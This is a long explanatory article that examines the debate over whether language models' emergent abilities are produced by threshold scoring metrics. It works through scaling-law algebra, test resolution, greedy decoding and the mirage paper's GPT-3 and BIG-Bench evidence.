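# Are emergent abilities of language models an artifact of the metric? The critique and its rebuttals

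## Emergent abilities and the ways language models are scored

Emergent abilities are abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict. Researchers defined the term this way in 2022, after several teams had published graphs in which scores on skills such as three-digit addition stayed near zero across smaller models and then rose sharply in the largest. In 2023, three Stanford researchers replied that the scoring rules had produced these jumps, and the debate has continued since. It is about how the probabilities a model assigns to text relate to the scores people give its answers.

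### Prediction and loss

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for each new token. Training uses text that people have already written, so the true next token is known at every point. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the true token more probability.

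Per-token loss measures how good a prediction was:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of one half, 2.30 at one tenth, and 4.61 at one hundredth. The pre-training loss is the average of this loss over general text like the text the model is trained on.

Pre-training loss falls with remarkable regularity as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

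$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase lowers it by some 16 percent. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, provided that none of the three ran short. The authors saw no bend in these trends over more than six orders of magnitude, though they expected the curves to flatten at some point before zero. A recent textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still gives the same exponents. The regularity is an observation, however, without an agreed theory behind it: according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss should follow a power law at all.

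### The claim of 2022

A developer can thus forecast a model's loss before training it. But the loss is an average over many kinds of text, while users care about particular abilities, such as adding correctly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argued that large models combine a predictable loss with specific capabilities that nobody can predict. It compared this to the weather, where single days are harder to forecast than seasonal averages. Any one task covers only a small part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

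Their first example was arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family (a set of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in the same way). The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the models on 2,000 random problems for each type of arithmetic problem, with a few solved examples in the prompt and credit only for the exact answer. On three-digit addition, according to Ganguli and colleagues' summary, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent right, the model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the model with 175 billion got 80 percent. Memorisation does not explain the result, because OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, and the wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, as if the model had attempted the calculation and made a mistake.

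The family contains no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is a line between two points. The larger model is about 13 times the size of the smaller one, but the usual logarithmic axis makes that gap look small.

Another of their examples is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give a score of 25 percent. The smaller versions of Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, scored under 30 percent, and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60 percent. The next largest had 7.1 billion parameters, so the gap in size is even wider here.

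Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many such curves and defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the small models, and that performance typically stays near random up to some critical scale, then rises to well above random. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the most used definition in the literature and count 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

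The definition does not tie an ability to a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's older LaMDA (137 billion), did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Thresholds have since fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100 percent accuracy on a set of simple additions for Llama 3 8B, which has fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that got more than nine in ten of its three-digit sums wrong. "Smaller" and "larger" in the definition therefore make sense only within a model family, or at least among models that are similar in everything but scale.

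### Sharpness and unpredictability

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the reply from Stanford, called "the mirage paper" below, identifies two properties in these claims, sharpness and unpredictability. The change is sharp if the ability goes from absent to present within a narrow range of scale. It is unpredictable if no one observing the smaller models could have told at what size it would come.

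Abruptness and unpredictability do not imply each other. Water freezes abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. A score can also be unpredictable without ever jumping, if it starts to rise slowly at a model size that nobody foresaw or levels off unexpectedly.

Wei and colleagues give an example of how unpredictable emergence can be. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one solved example in the prompt. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and proposed training a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled PaLM, which, like GPT-3, reads text in only one direction, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and its score rose clearly above chance without the change in architecture.

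Changing the scoring rule can remove a sharp jump from a graph, but this alone does not show that someone who saw only the small models' results would have predicted the large model's performance. The critique and its rebuttals therefore treat sharpness and unpredictability differently.

### BIG-Bench and its metrics

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Each task is a set of questions, called items. The tasks range from arithmetic and unscrambling words to transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and questions in Persian. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that the BIG-Bench researchers found "breakthroughs", their term for rapid jumps at some threshold scale, on about 5 percent of the tasks. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 of the tasks by hand. Because the phrase "near-random" leaves room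 for judgement, two of the researchers decided the labels together. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

The tasks use 39 different preferred metrics between them, by the mirage paper's count. A handful matter for the dispute.

Exact match gives a score of 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, so lower is better. The log-probability of the correct answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target, regardless of what the model writes. It equals the sum of the log-probabilities of the target's tokens, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and reversing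 the sign gives the average per-token loss on the answer.

Two further metrics apply to multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice accuracy, which BIG-Bench calls Multiple Choice Grade, is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability, so each question scores 1 or 0. The Brier score, where lower is better, sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest).

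The table shows how three imaginary models, with invented probabilities, score on 48 plus 76, a sample sum from the GPT-3 paper. It assumes that each digit of the answer, 124, is one token. The options in the multiple-choice version are 124, 114, 134 and 214.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct digit at each step | 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 |
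| Answer written | 113 | 114 | 124 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of 124 | −3.32 | −1.13 | −0.18 |
| Probabilities of the four options | 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The medium model's answer omits the carry, but the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.324 (0.90 × 0.40 × 0.90), nine times the small model's 0.036. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are zero for both models and 1 for the large model, because they are threshold metrics, which give full credit above a line and none below it. The log-probability and the Brier score improve with each increase in model size, because they are continuous metrics, which register small changes in the model's probabilities.

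Token edit distance is usually counted as continuous too, although it moves in whole steps on a single answer and only its average over many items changes gradually. Its size also has little to do with the size of the numerical error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an output of 2724 is one edit away from the target but wrong by 7,000. The distance also depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* notes that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have single tokens for numbers of several digits, such as 147, while Gemma 2 works digit by digit. If 124 is one token, replacing it takes one edit whichever wrong number the model wrote, so the distance carries no more information than exact match.

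### The observation before the critique

Researchers had seen the pattern in the table in real models before anyone based a critique on it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with model size, even as the answers themselves seemed to pass through distinct "phases of learning". Srivastava and colleagues later found that on BIG-Bench tasks where accuracy jumped, the log-probability of the correct answer had already been improving smoothly. They suggested that the choice of metric might partly explain the jumps.

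Wei and colleagues checked this on six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six by the usual metrics. But their loss on the correct answers was already falling as size increased, so they were improving in a way that the usual metrics did not capture. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also had a visible bend, or "elbow", at the size where the error rate began to drop, so both measures changed at that threshold.

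"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps, because they also occur on classification tasks, where the model has no long string to get exactly right. The falling loss also could not be used to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

The mirage paper went further than either group by claiming that its explanation was likely sufficient for the whole phenomenon, not just part of it. Its metric-artifact critique holds that a model's per-token predictions improve smoothly with scale, but that threshold metrics, combined with too few test items to register the rare successes of small models, make this improvement look like a sudden leap. The paper also argues that progress looks smooth and predictable when researchers score the same outputs with a continuous metric, so the reported emergent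 abilities may come from the choice of metric rather than from any sudden change in the models.

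## How smooth gains per token become a jump in exact-match scores

Schaeffer and colleagues give their explanation in a short piece of algebra. It explains the long flat stretch in the published graphs well, but the steep rise that follows much less well.

### From loss to exact match

Write $N$ for the number of parameters, $L$ for the number of tokens in the target answer and $\ell$ for the per-token loss. The derivation assumes that within a model family the loss follows a power law:

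$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The constant $c$ is the model size at which the loss equals 1. Because $\alpha$ is negative, the loss falls as $N$ grows. Kaplan and colleagues measured a law of this form on general text, with $\alpha = -0.076$. The mirage argument uses the power law as an illustration and does not depend on it.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

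$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Now suppose that the scorer gives credit only when all $L$ tokens are right, and that each token is right with the same probability $p$ whatever happens at the others. The probabilities multiply:

$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

With token edit distance, the per-token errors add up instead. Each of the $L$ tokens is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected number of edits is about $L(1-p)$.

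As answers get longer, the exact-match score falls much faster than the edit distance rises. At $p = 0.9$, a model gets 35 percent of 10-token answers exactly right, 12 percent of 20-token answers and 1.5 percent of 40-token answers. Its edit distance at those lengths is 1, 2 and 4.

### A worked example

The table shows an imaginary model family in which every tenfold increase in size halves the per-token loss, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about −0.30. All its values follow from the formulas above, and the sizes are only labels.

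| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.0875 | 0.044 |
| Probability of the correct token | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Exact match, 5 tokens | 3% | 17% | 42% | 65% | 80% |
| Exact match, 20 tokens | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 3% | 17% | 42% |
| Edit distance, 20 tokens | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
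| Likely score on 100 items of 20 tokens | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 42 |

The probability of a correct token rises most between the two smallest models, from 0.50 to 0.70. Edit distance also improves most there, by more than four tokens. Over the same step, the exact-match rate on 20 tokens rises about 1,100-fold, from one in 1.2 million to one in 1,100, but both values look like zero on a graph with a linear scale. The visible rise in exact match comes at larger model sizes, where the per-token gains are shrinking.

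Someone who saw only exact match on 20 tokens would conclude that the ability was absent up to a billion parameters and appeared somewhere around 10 billion. But edit distance on the same outputs shows that the models had been improving all along, with diminishing returns.

### What a test of 100 items can record

According to the mirage paper, three factors together "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes. The first is the choice of metric, and another is the test's resolution, the smallest difference it can register. Scores on a 100-item test move in steps of one percentage point. The 1-billion-parameter model in the example has a true success rate of 0.09 percent, so it scores zero on such a test about 91 times out of 100. The model a tenth of its size almost always scores zero, so the test cannot distinguish the two.

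A score of zero on 100 items is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model with a true success rate of 3 percent would score zero about one time in twenty. Getting one success on average would take about 1,100 items for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 1.2 million for the smallest.

Edit distance suffers much less from this problem, both because it gives partial credit and because it uses more observations. A hundred answers of 20 tokens provide 2,000 separate observations of the per-token error rate. The paper's appendix therefore gives the resolution for that rate as 1/(number of items × answer length). Exact match reduces the same 2,000 observations to 100 right-or-wrong scores, and for a small model nearly all of those scores are the same.

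Besides adding test items, researchers can sample more answers to each one, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to an item until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. With a ceiling of about 100,000 attempts per item, it can measure success rates near one in 100,000. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that small models that an ordinary test would score at zero had success rates around that level, which rose steadily with model size. One of their tasks was Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that other researchers had cited as emergent, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji.

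This is good support for the critique's point about resolution, and Hu and colleagues present it that way. They reject its point about changing the metric, because a smooth substitute does not explain why the score people care about rises suddenly.

However, a very low success rate, such as one in 100,000, may come entirely from guessing. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words, such as "it", because a random answer could match them. Their method does not yet work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets a quarter of the answers right and hides the small gains they want to measure.

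Developers also train few large models, which can hide the start of the rise. If the imaginary family had only its 100-million, 1-billion and 1-trillion-parameter members, its scores on the 100-item test would be 0, 0 and 42, and the intermediate scores of 3 and 17 would be missing. Real families have such gaps. The four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was about 26 times the size of the next largest.

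A gap in scale between tested models makes a rise in their scores surprising, but it does not make the rise steep. A straight line drawn across the gap has the average slope of the true curve between the two points, so the true curve must be at least as steep as the line somewhere in between. If the line climbs 70 points over one order of magnitude, the models' scores also rose by 70 points over that range.

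### How steep the curve can be

Taking logarithms twice puts the exact-match formula in a form that separates the effect of length from the effect of size:

$$\ln(-\ln \text{exact match}) = \ln L + \alpha \ln (N/c)$$

The left-hand side is a straight line in $\ln N$ with slope $\alpha$, and the length $L$ affects only the intercept. A longer target therefore shifts the exact-match curve to the right on the logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. In the table, the 20-token row is the 5-token row shifted two columns to the right, so 3, 17 and 42 percent appear again at models 100 times the size. In general, a target $k$ times as long shifts the curve by a factor of $k^{1/|\alpha|}$ in size.

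Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same factor for answers with $k$ separate fields, all of which must be right. They assume a power law for the error rate instead of the loss, which makes little difference once errors are rare. They also write that the exact-match score can rise "arbitrarily more steeply" than confidence in a single field. This is consistent with the result above because they measure steepness against $p$, and $p^L$ does get steeper against $p$ as $L$ grows. The curve does not get steeper against the logarithm of model size, because the score for a longer answer rises at values of $p$ closer to 1, where each tenfold increase in size adds less to $p$. Under the power law, this slower growth in $p$ exactly cancels the added steepness of $p^L$.

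Published graphs of emergent abilities have model size or compute on the horizontal axis, so the second kind of steepness is the relevant one. The formula limits how large it can be. The exact-match curve is steepest where the score is $1/e$, or 37 percent, where it gains about $0.85 \times |\alpha|$ per tenfold increase in size, for any length of answer. That is 25 percentage points in the worked example and 6 points with the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, −0.076.

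Schaeffer and colleagues plot their formula for targets of one to five tokens, and the curves for longer targets look more like emergence because they begin with a flat stretch near zero. The one-token curve starts partway up the left edge of the graph, so only the longer curve, at five tokens, seems to show an ability that was absent and then appeared.

The ceiling makes a test possible. Suppose a score rises from 10 to 50 percent within a tenfold increase in model size. The loss summed over the answer must then fall from 2.30 to 0.69, a factor of 3.3, whatever the answer's length. That is a drop of 70 percent and requires an exponent of about −0.52. General text loss falls much more slowly. Its exponent is −0.076, so a tenfold larger model has a loss about 16 percent lower. *Agentic Large Language Models* also gives Kaplan's exponent for the amount of training text, −0.095, which is only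 slightly steeper. At −0.076, the rise from 10 to 50 percent would take almost seven orders of magnitude in model size.

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Fitting the formula to this rise requires an exponent of about −0.93. With that exponent, the formula predicts a score of about half a percent for a 6-billion-parameter model, consistent with the reported scores of under 1 percent. A formula of this form can therefore fit the GPT-3 result, provided that the exponent for loss on the answers was about twelve times the exponent for loss on general text.

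The loss on sums may have fallen faster than the loss on general text. General text contains a lot that no model can predict, such as which name a novelist will pick, and this unavoidable part of the loss makes the measured exponent look small. The loss on the answer to a sum has no such part, because the sum determines the answer. Sums are also too small a share of the training text for a fast fall in their loss to show in the average. Schaeffer and colleagues do not commit to any exponent, so a steep one does not refute them.

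Exact match turns a smooth decline in loss into a flat stretch followed by a climb, for any exponent. How steep the climb is depends on how fast the loss on that task falls, which is a property of the models, not the metric. If the loss on answers drops by 70 percent or more over one order of magnitude while the loss on everything else drops by 16 percent, the models are learning that task unusually quickly at that scale, and a continuous metric would show it too. The critique's three factors don't include this. "Fully explained" is therefore too strong for any graph with a steep rise, unless someone has measured the loss on the task and found that it falls fast enough.

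There is some evidence that the formula has the right shape for whole benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = A/C^{\alpha}$$

to twelve benchmarks, where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ is now positive. This is the exact-match formula with compute in the place of size and with $A$ absorbing the length. They chose it after noticing that $\ln(-\ln \text{accuracy})$ ran roughly straight against the logarithm of compute. An ordinary power law for accuracy would not do, because some of the curves bend upwards at first and flatten later.

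The fit does little to explain why the formula has the right shape, though. Several of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, for which Krajewski and colleagues first subtract the score expected from guessing. A model doesn't have to produce a string of correct tokens on these tests, yet the same formula fits about as well. So multiplying token probabilities is evidently not the only way to get such a curve.

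### Tokens that depend on each other

The step from $p$ to $p^L$ has attracted more suspicion than it deserves. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", and that they keep it because the results resemble the published graphs. Tokens in an answer do depend on each other. For example, a model that gets the carry wrong in a sum usually gets the next digit wrong too.

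But exact match does not need independence. When software samples an answer token by token, the probability of the whole target is

$$P(y_1)\times P(y_2 \mid y_1)\times \dots \times P(y_L \mid y_1,\dots,y_{L-1})$$

where every factor is also conditional on the question. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. The logarithm of the product is the log-probability of the target, so exact match for one item is $e^{-L\bar{\ell}}$ with no approximation at all, if $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over that item's tokens. What happens after a mistake does not matter, since the answer has already failed.

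Most tokenizers can spell the same string in more than one way. Hu and colleagues give the example of "123", which GPT-4's tokenizer can build from one, two or three tokens. The chain rule gives the probability of one spelling, which slightly understates the model's chance of producing the string. The true chance is the sum of the probabilities of all its spellings.

The real assumption is that a single constant $p$ can replace the separate factors. In the previous section's table, the medium-sized model gave the three digits of 124 probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90. Their product is 0.32, but the cube of their average, 0.73, is 0.39. One hard token lowers the probability of the whole answer, and averaging the probabilities understates this effect, while averaging the losses does not.

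Averaging over items introduces an error of the opposite sign. Suppose half the items have a total loss of 1 and the other half have 6. The formula gives an exact-match score of 3 percent for the mean loss of 3.5, but the true score is 18.5 percent, nearly all of it from the easy half. The appendix of the mirage paper makes this substitution and describes it as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". A more serious problem is that the derivation takes the logarithm of a score that can be zero, but its result is still correct when errors are independent and occur at a constant rate.

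Hu and colleagues need less. They start from the chain rule and let every token have its own difficulty $c_i$, so that its loss is $c_i N^{-\alpha}$. If the exponent is the same for all tokens, the losses add up to a single power law:

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

The curve has the same form as before, even without assuming that $p$ is constant or that tokens are independent. The derivation still assumes the common exponent and a loss that goes to zero for a good enough model.

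If the exponents differ, progress on the double-logarithmic plot should slow down, because the tokens that improve fastest soon contribute little to the total and the slowest ones come to dominate it. On several tasks, Hu and colleagues instead found that the success rate improved faster and faster with size, which they call accelerated emergence. The curves rose smoothly, without a jump, but no mixture of power-law tokens within an answer can produce them. On those tasks, the loss of at least some tokens must have fallen faster than a power law.

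Independence matters more for edit distance, although nobody seems to have worried about it there. The value $L(1-p)$ assumes that after a mistake, a model is as likely as before to get the next token right. If instead every token after the first mistake were wrong, the edit distances for 20 tokens in the worked example would be 19.0, 17.6, 14.9, 11.0 and 7.0, not 10.1, 5.9, 3.2, 1.7 and 0.9. The improvement would still be gradual, but it would start slowly and then speed up. How smooth edit distance looks therefore depends in part on how models behave after a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for.

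The appendix also contains two slips on edit distance, in both the preprint and the published version. It defines $\epsilon$ as the probability of an error at each token but gives the expected distance as about $L(1-\epsilon)$, which should be $L\epsilon$. The main text has the correct $L(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct token, so no result changes. The appendix also treats the number of mismatched positions as a lower bound on the edit distance, but it is an upper bound for outputs of the right length. If the target is 12345 and the model writes 01234, all five positions differ, but deleting the 0 and adding a 5 at the end corrects the answer in two edits.

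### When the software always takes the likeliest token

Everything so far assumes that the software samples each token according to its probability. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Schaeffer and colleagues collected GPT-3 outputs both ways. Greedy decoding puts a threshold at every token, because the software picks the correct token only if it is more probable than every alternative. It always picks a correct token with a probability of 0.7, which sampling would pick seven times in ten, but never picks one with a probability of 0.4 if a rival has 0.5.

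Zhao (2026) describes the general case in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, a threshold metric jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, however slowly the score rises.

In the worked example, the 1-billion-parameter model gives every correct token a probability of 0.70. It produces a correct 20-token answer about once in 1,100 attempts with sampling, and every time with greedy decoding. The next smaller model gives each correct token a probability of 0.497. With greedy decoding, it fails every time if a single wrong token has a slightly higher probability at even one step. The exact-match score could therefore rise from 0 to 100 percent between these two models, far exceeding the ceiling on steepness described earlier, without any unusual fall in the loss.

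Greedy decoding gives the metric-artifact critique its best answer to the steepness test, although the mirage paper's formula does not include it. Under greedy decoding, the model produces the correct token once that token becomes the most probable one. Accuracy can jump from 0 to 100 percent only if this happens for every token of every item at about the same model size. Because items differ in difficulty, it happens at different sizes, and the wider the spread of sizes, the more gradual the aggregate curve. The curve's steepness therefore depends on how similar the benchmark's items are, which $\alpha$ and $L$ do not describe.

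With greedy decoding, edit distance is no longer a linear function of $p$, because it counts errors in the generated text, where each token changes from wrong to right at a threshold. It still softens the jump by spreading it over the tokens of an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer stays continuous because it does not depend on the generated text.

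## What the mirage paper tested and found

The algebra shows that a threshold metric could turn steady progress into a jump. To test whether this had happened in the published cases, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored GPT-3's arithmetic in two ways, searched the BIG-Bench results for patterns, and produced jumps of their own in image models. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

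### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored twice

The mirage paper first tested GPT-3 because outsiders could query it and its arithmetic was a prominent example of emergence. It tested the four available models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples.

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from the formula for exact match. Even when exact match jumps, edit distance on the same outputs should improve gradually. With a larger test, the small models' exact-match scores should turn out to be low but not zero. Each extra token in the answer should multiply the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. They report that all three predictions held.

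The rescoring is the cleanest part of the design because it applies both metrics to the same outputs, so any difference in the results can only come from the scoring. When answers had four or five digits, exact match gave the familiar pattern of low scores for the smaller models and a leap for the largest, whereas scores under edit distance improved gradually with model size.

This experiment gives weaker evidence about how gradual the underlying progress was. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so an abrupt change anywhere in that gap would produce the same four points as a slow one. Berti and colleagues also find that the edit-distance curves for both addition and multiplication are less regular than described. Nobody measured the loss on the correct answers in this experiment. Edit distance scores the written text, so these results cannot show that the loss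 on sums fell fast enough to explain the steep part of the exact-match curve.

The graphs for the prediction about length show answers of one to five digits, but the sum of two four-digit numbers always has four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain where the shorter answers came from. If they came from adding smaller numbers, those sums were also easier, and the graphs do not separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

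### More test items

To test the prediction about small models, Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and measured exact match again. Every model scored above chance on both tasks, including the one with 350 million parameters. This confirms that the earlier test was too small to show real differences between the small models. Hu and colleagues later found the same on other tasks using PassUntil.

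Scoring above chance takes little skill in arithmetic, though. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take 17,999 values, so a random guess among them is right about once in 18,000 attempts. A model that gets the leading digits right and guesses the last two would succeed once in 100 attempts, far above chance, without being able to add. The result therefore rules out random answering by small models but does not establish that they have a weak version of the large model's skill. The description of the experiment also omits the number of extra problems and the chance level.

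The graph of these results has a logarithmic vertical axis, so the step from 10 to 100 percent is as tall as the step from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. This is a sensible way to show very low success rates, but it flattens the top of the curve. Berti and colleagues point out that for answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rises from below 10 percent in the smaller models to nearly 100 percent in the largest. They deny that anything has "evaporated", the word used in the mirage paper's caption. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match with the formula and offer no error bounds or statistical test.

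As a rough check, the formula implies that a rise in accuracy from 10 to 90 percent between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters requires the total loss on an answer to fall by 95 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.95. GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition required a similar exponent, −0.93. Both are far steeper than the exponent for general text. The extra test items therefore explain the flat stretch at the bottom of the curve but not its steep end.

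### The emergence score

Outsiders had no access to most of the other models with reported emergent abilities in early 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model family, it should do so under every reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, emergence should appear mainly under a few metrics that apply a threshold or otherwise respond nonlinearly to errors.

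They needed a way to detect jumps automatically in a large collection of curves. Srivastava and colleagues had already proposed one for BIG-Bench. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the scores of a family's models in order of size:

$$\text{emergence score} = s \times \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign $s$ is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score. The numerator is the range of the scores, and the denominator is in effect the typical change in score from one model to the next. A curve gets a high emergence score if most of these changes are small and one or two are large.

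A few short series illustrate some odd properties of the formula. The second series is from Berti and colleagues, and the others are made up.

| Scores of successive models (%) | Range | Median step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1, 30.0 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 80 | 80 | 0 | undefined |

A leap from 20 to 90 percent gets an emergence score of 8.5, while a gain of five points after a flat stretch gets 50. The most extreme case of emergence, a row of zeros followed by high performance, makes the formula divide by zero. A straight line's score equals its number of steps, so scores also depend on how many models a family contains.

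Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The five included exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures how much of a reference text reappears in the output in the same order. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent, so it too can exaggerate small changes.

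The count of five depends on the cutoff score. Berti and colleagues read the paper as requiring a score above 100, though its text does not state this cutoff, and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count too. Their own example of a jump scores 8.5, which is below even this looser cutoff, so the choice of formula may matter more than the cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues write that a high score only suggests emergence, and they then turned to a hand-compiled list.

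### Ninety-two percent of what?

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, along with the model at which each ability appeared. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these cases fall under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy account for more than 92 percent of them. If the percentage refers to the 67 tasks, that is 62 tasks.

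This figure is one of the paper's best-known results, but its meaning depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If 92 percent of all tasks used them, then 92 percent of emergent tasks would use them too, even if the metric had no influence.

No exact base rate for the two metrics seems to be available, but *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) provides a close figure. Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a program to predict language models' scores from past BIG-Bench experiments. Each record gave one model's score on one task, under the metric that BIG-Bench prefers for that task. While cleaning the data, they kept only records scored by exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L-Sum, which made up 93 percent of the records they had at that point.

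The share of the two metrics without ROUGE-L-Sum must be lower, by an amount that Ye and colleagues do not give. The consequences are easy to calculate. If the two metrics cover a share $b$ of all tasks and 92 percent of the emergent ones, then emergence is

$$\frac{0.92}{0.08}\times\frac{1-b}{b}$$

times as common under them as under the remaining metrics. With $b$ at 50 percent, the ratio would be 11.5, which would be strong support for the critique. At 80 percent it would be 2.9, and at 90 percent only 1.3. At 92 percent there would be no difference.

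Ye and colleagues' figure points to the upper end of this range, but they counted records, not tasks, so a task with many subtasks weighs more. They also excluded tasks that run as computer code instead of as a fixed list of questions. If those tasks more often have their own metrics, the two common metrics cover a smaller share of BIG-Bench as a whole, and the 92 percent is more informative than it looks here. On present evidence, the 92 percent is at most weak support.

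The same reasoning applies to the 34 metrics under which the emergence score detected no emergence. Some have names such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score" and "targets_reached", which suggests that each is used for only one or two tasks. A metric used for so few tasks has few chances to show a jump, which would partly explain why emergence was absent under most metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task under several metrics, so real jumps should appear under the other metrics too. However, Wei's list names tasks and models but no metrics. If each entry is assigned the metric BIG-Bench prefers for that task, which is the obvious choice, the list doesn't show how the same task would look under a different metric. Counting emergent tasks by metric then compares different tasks, and those scored by exact match may differ from the rest in difficulty or number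 of steps. A fair test has to hold the task and the model fixed and change only the metric.

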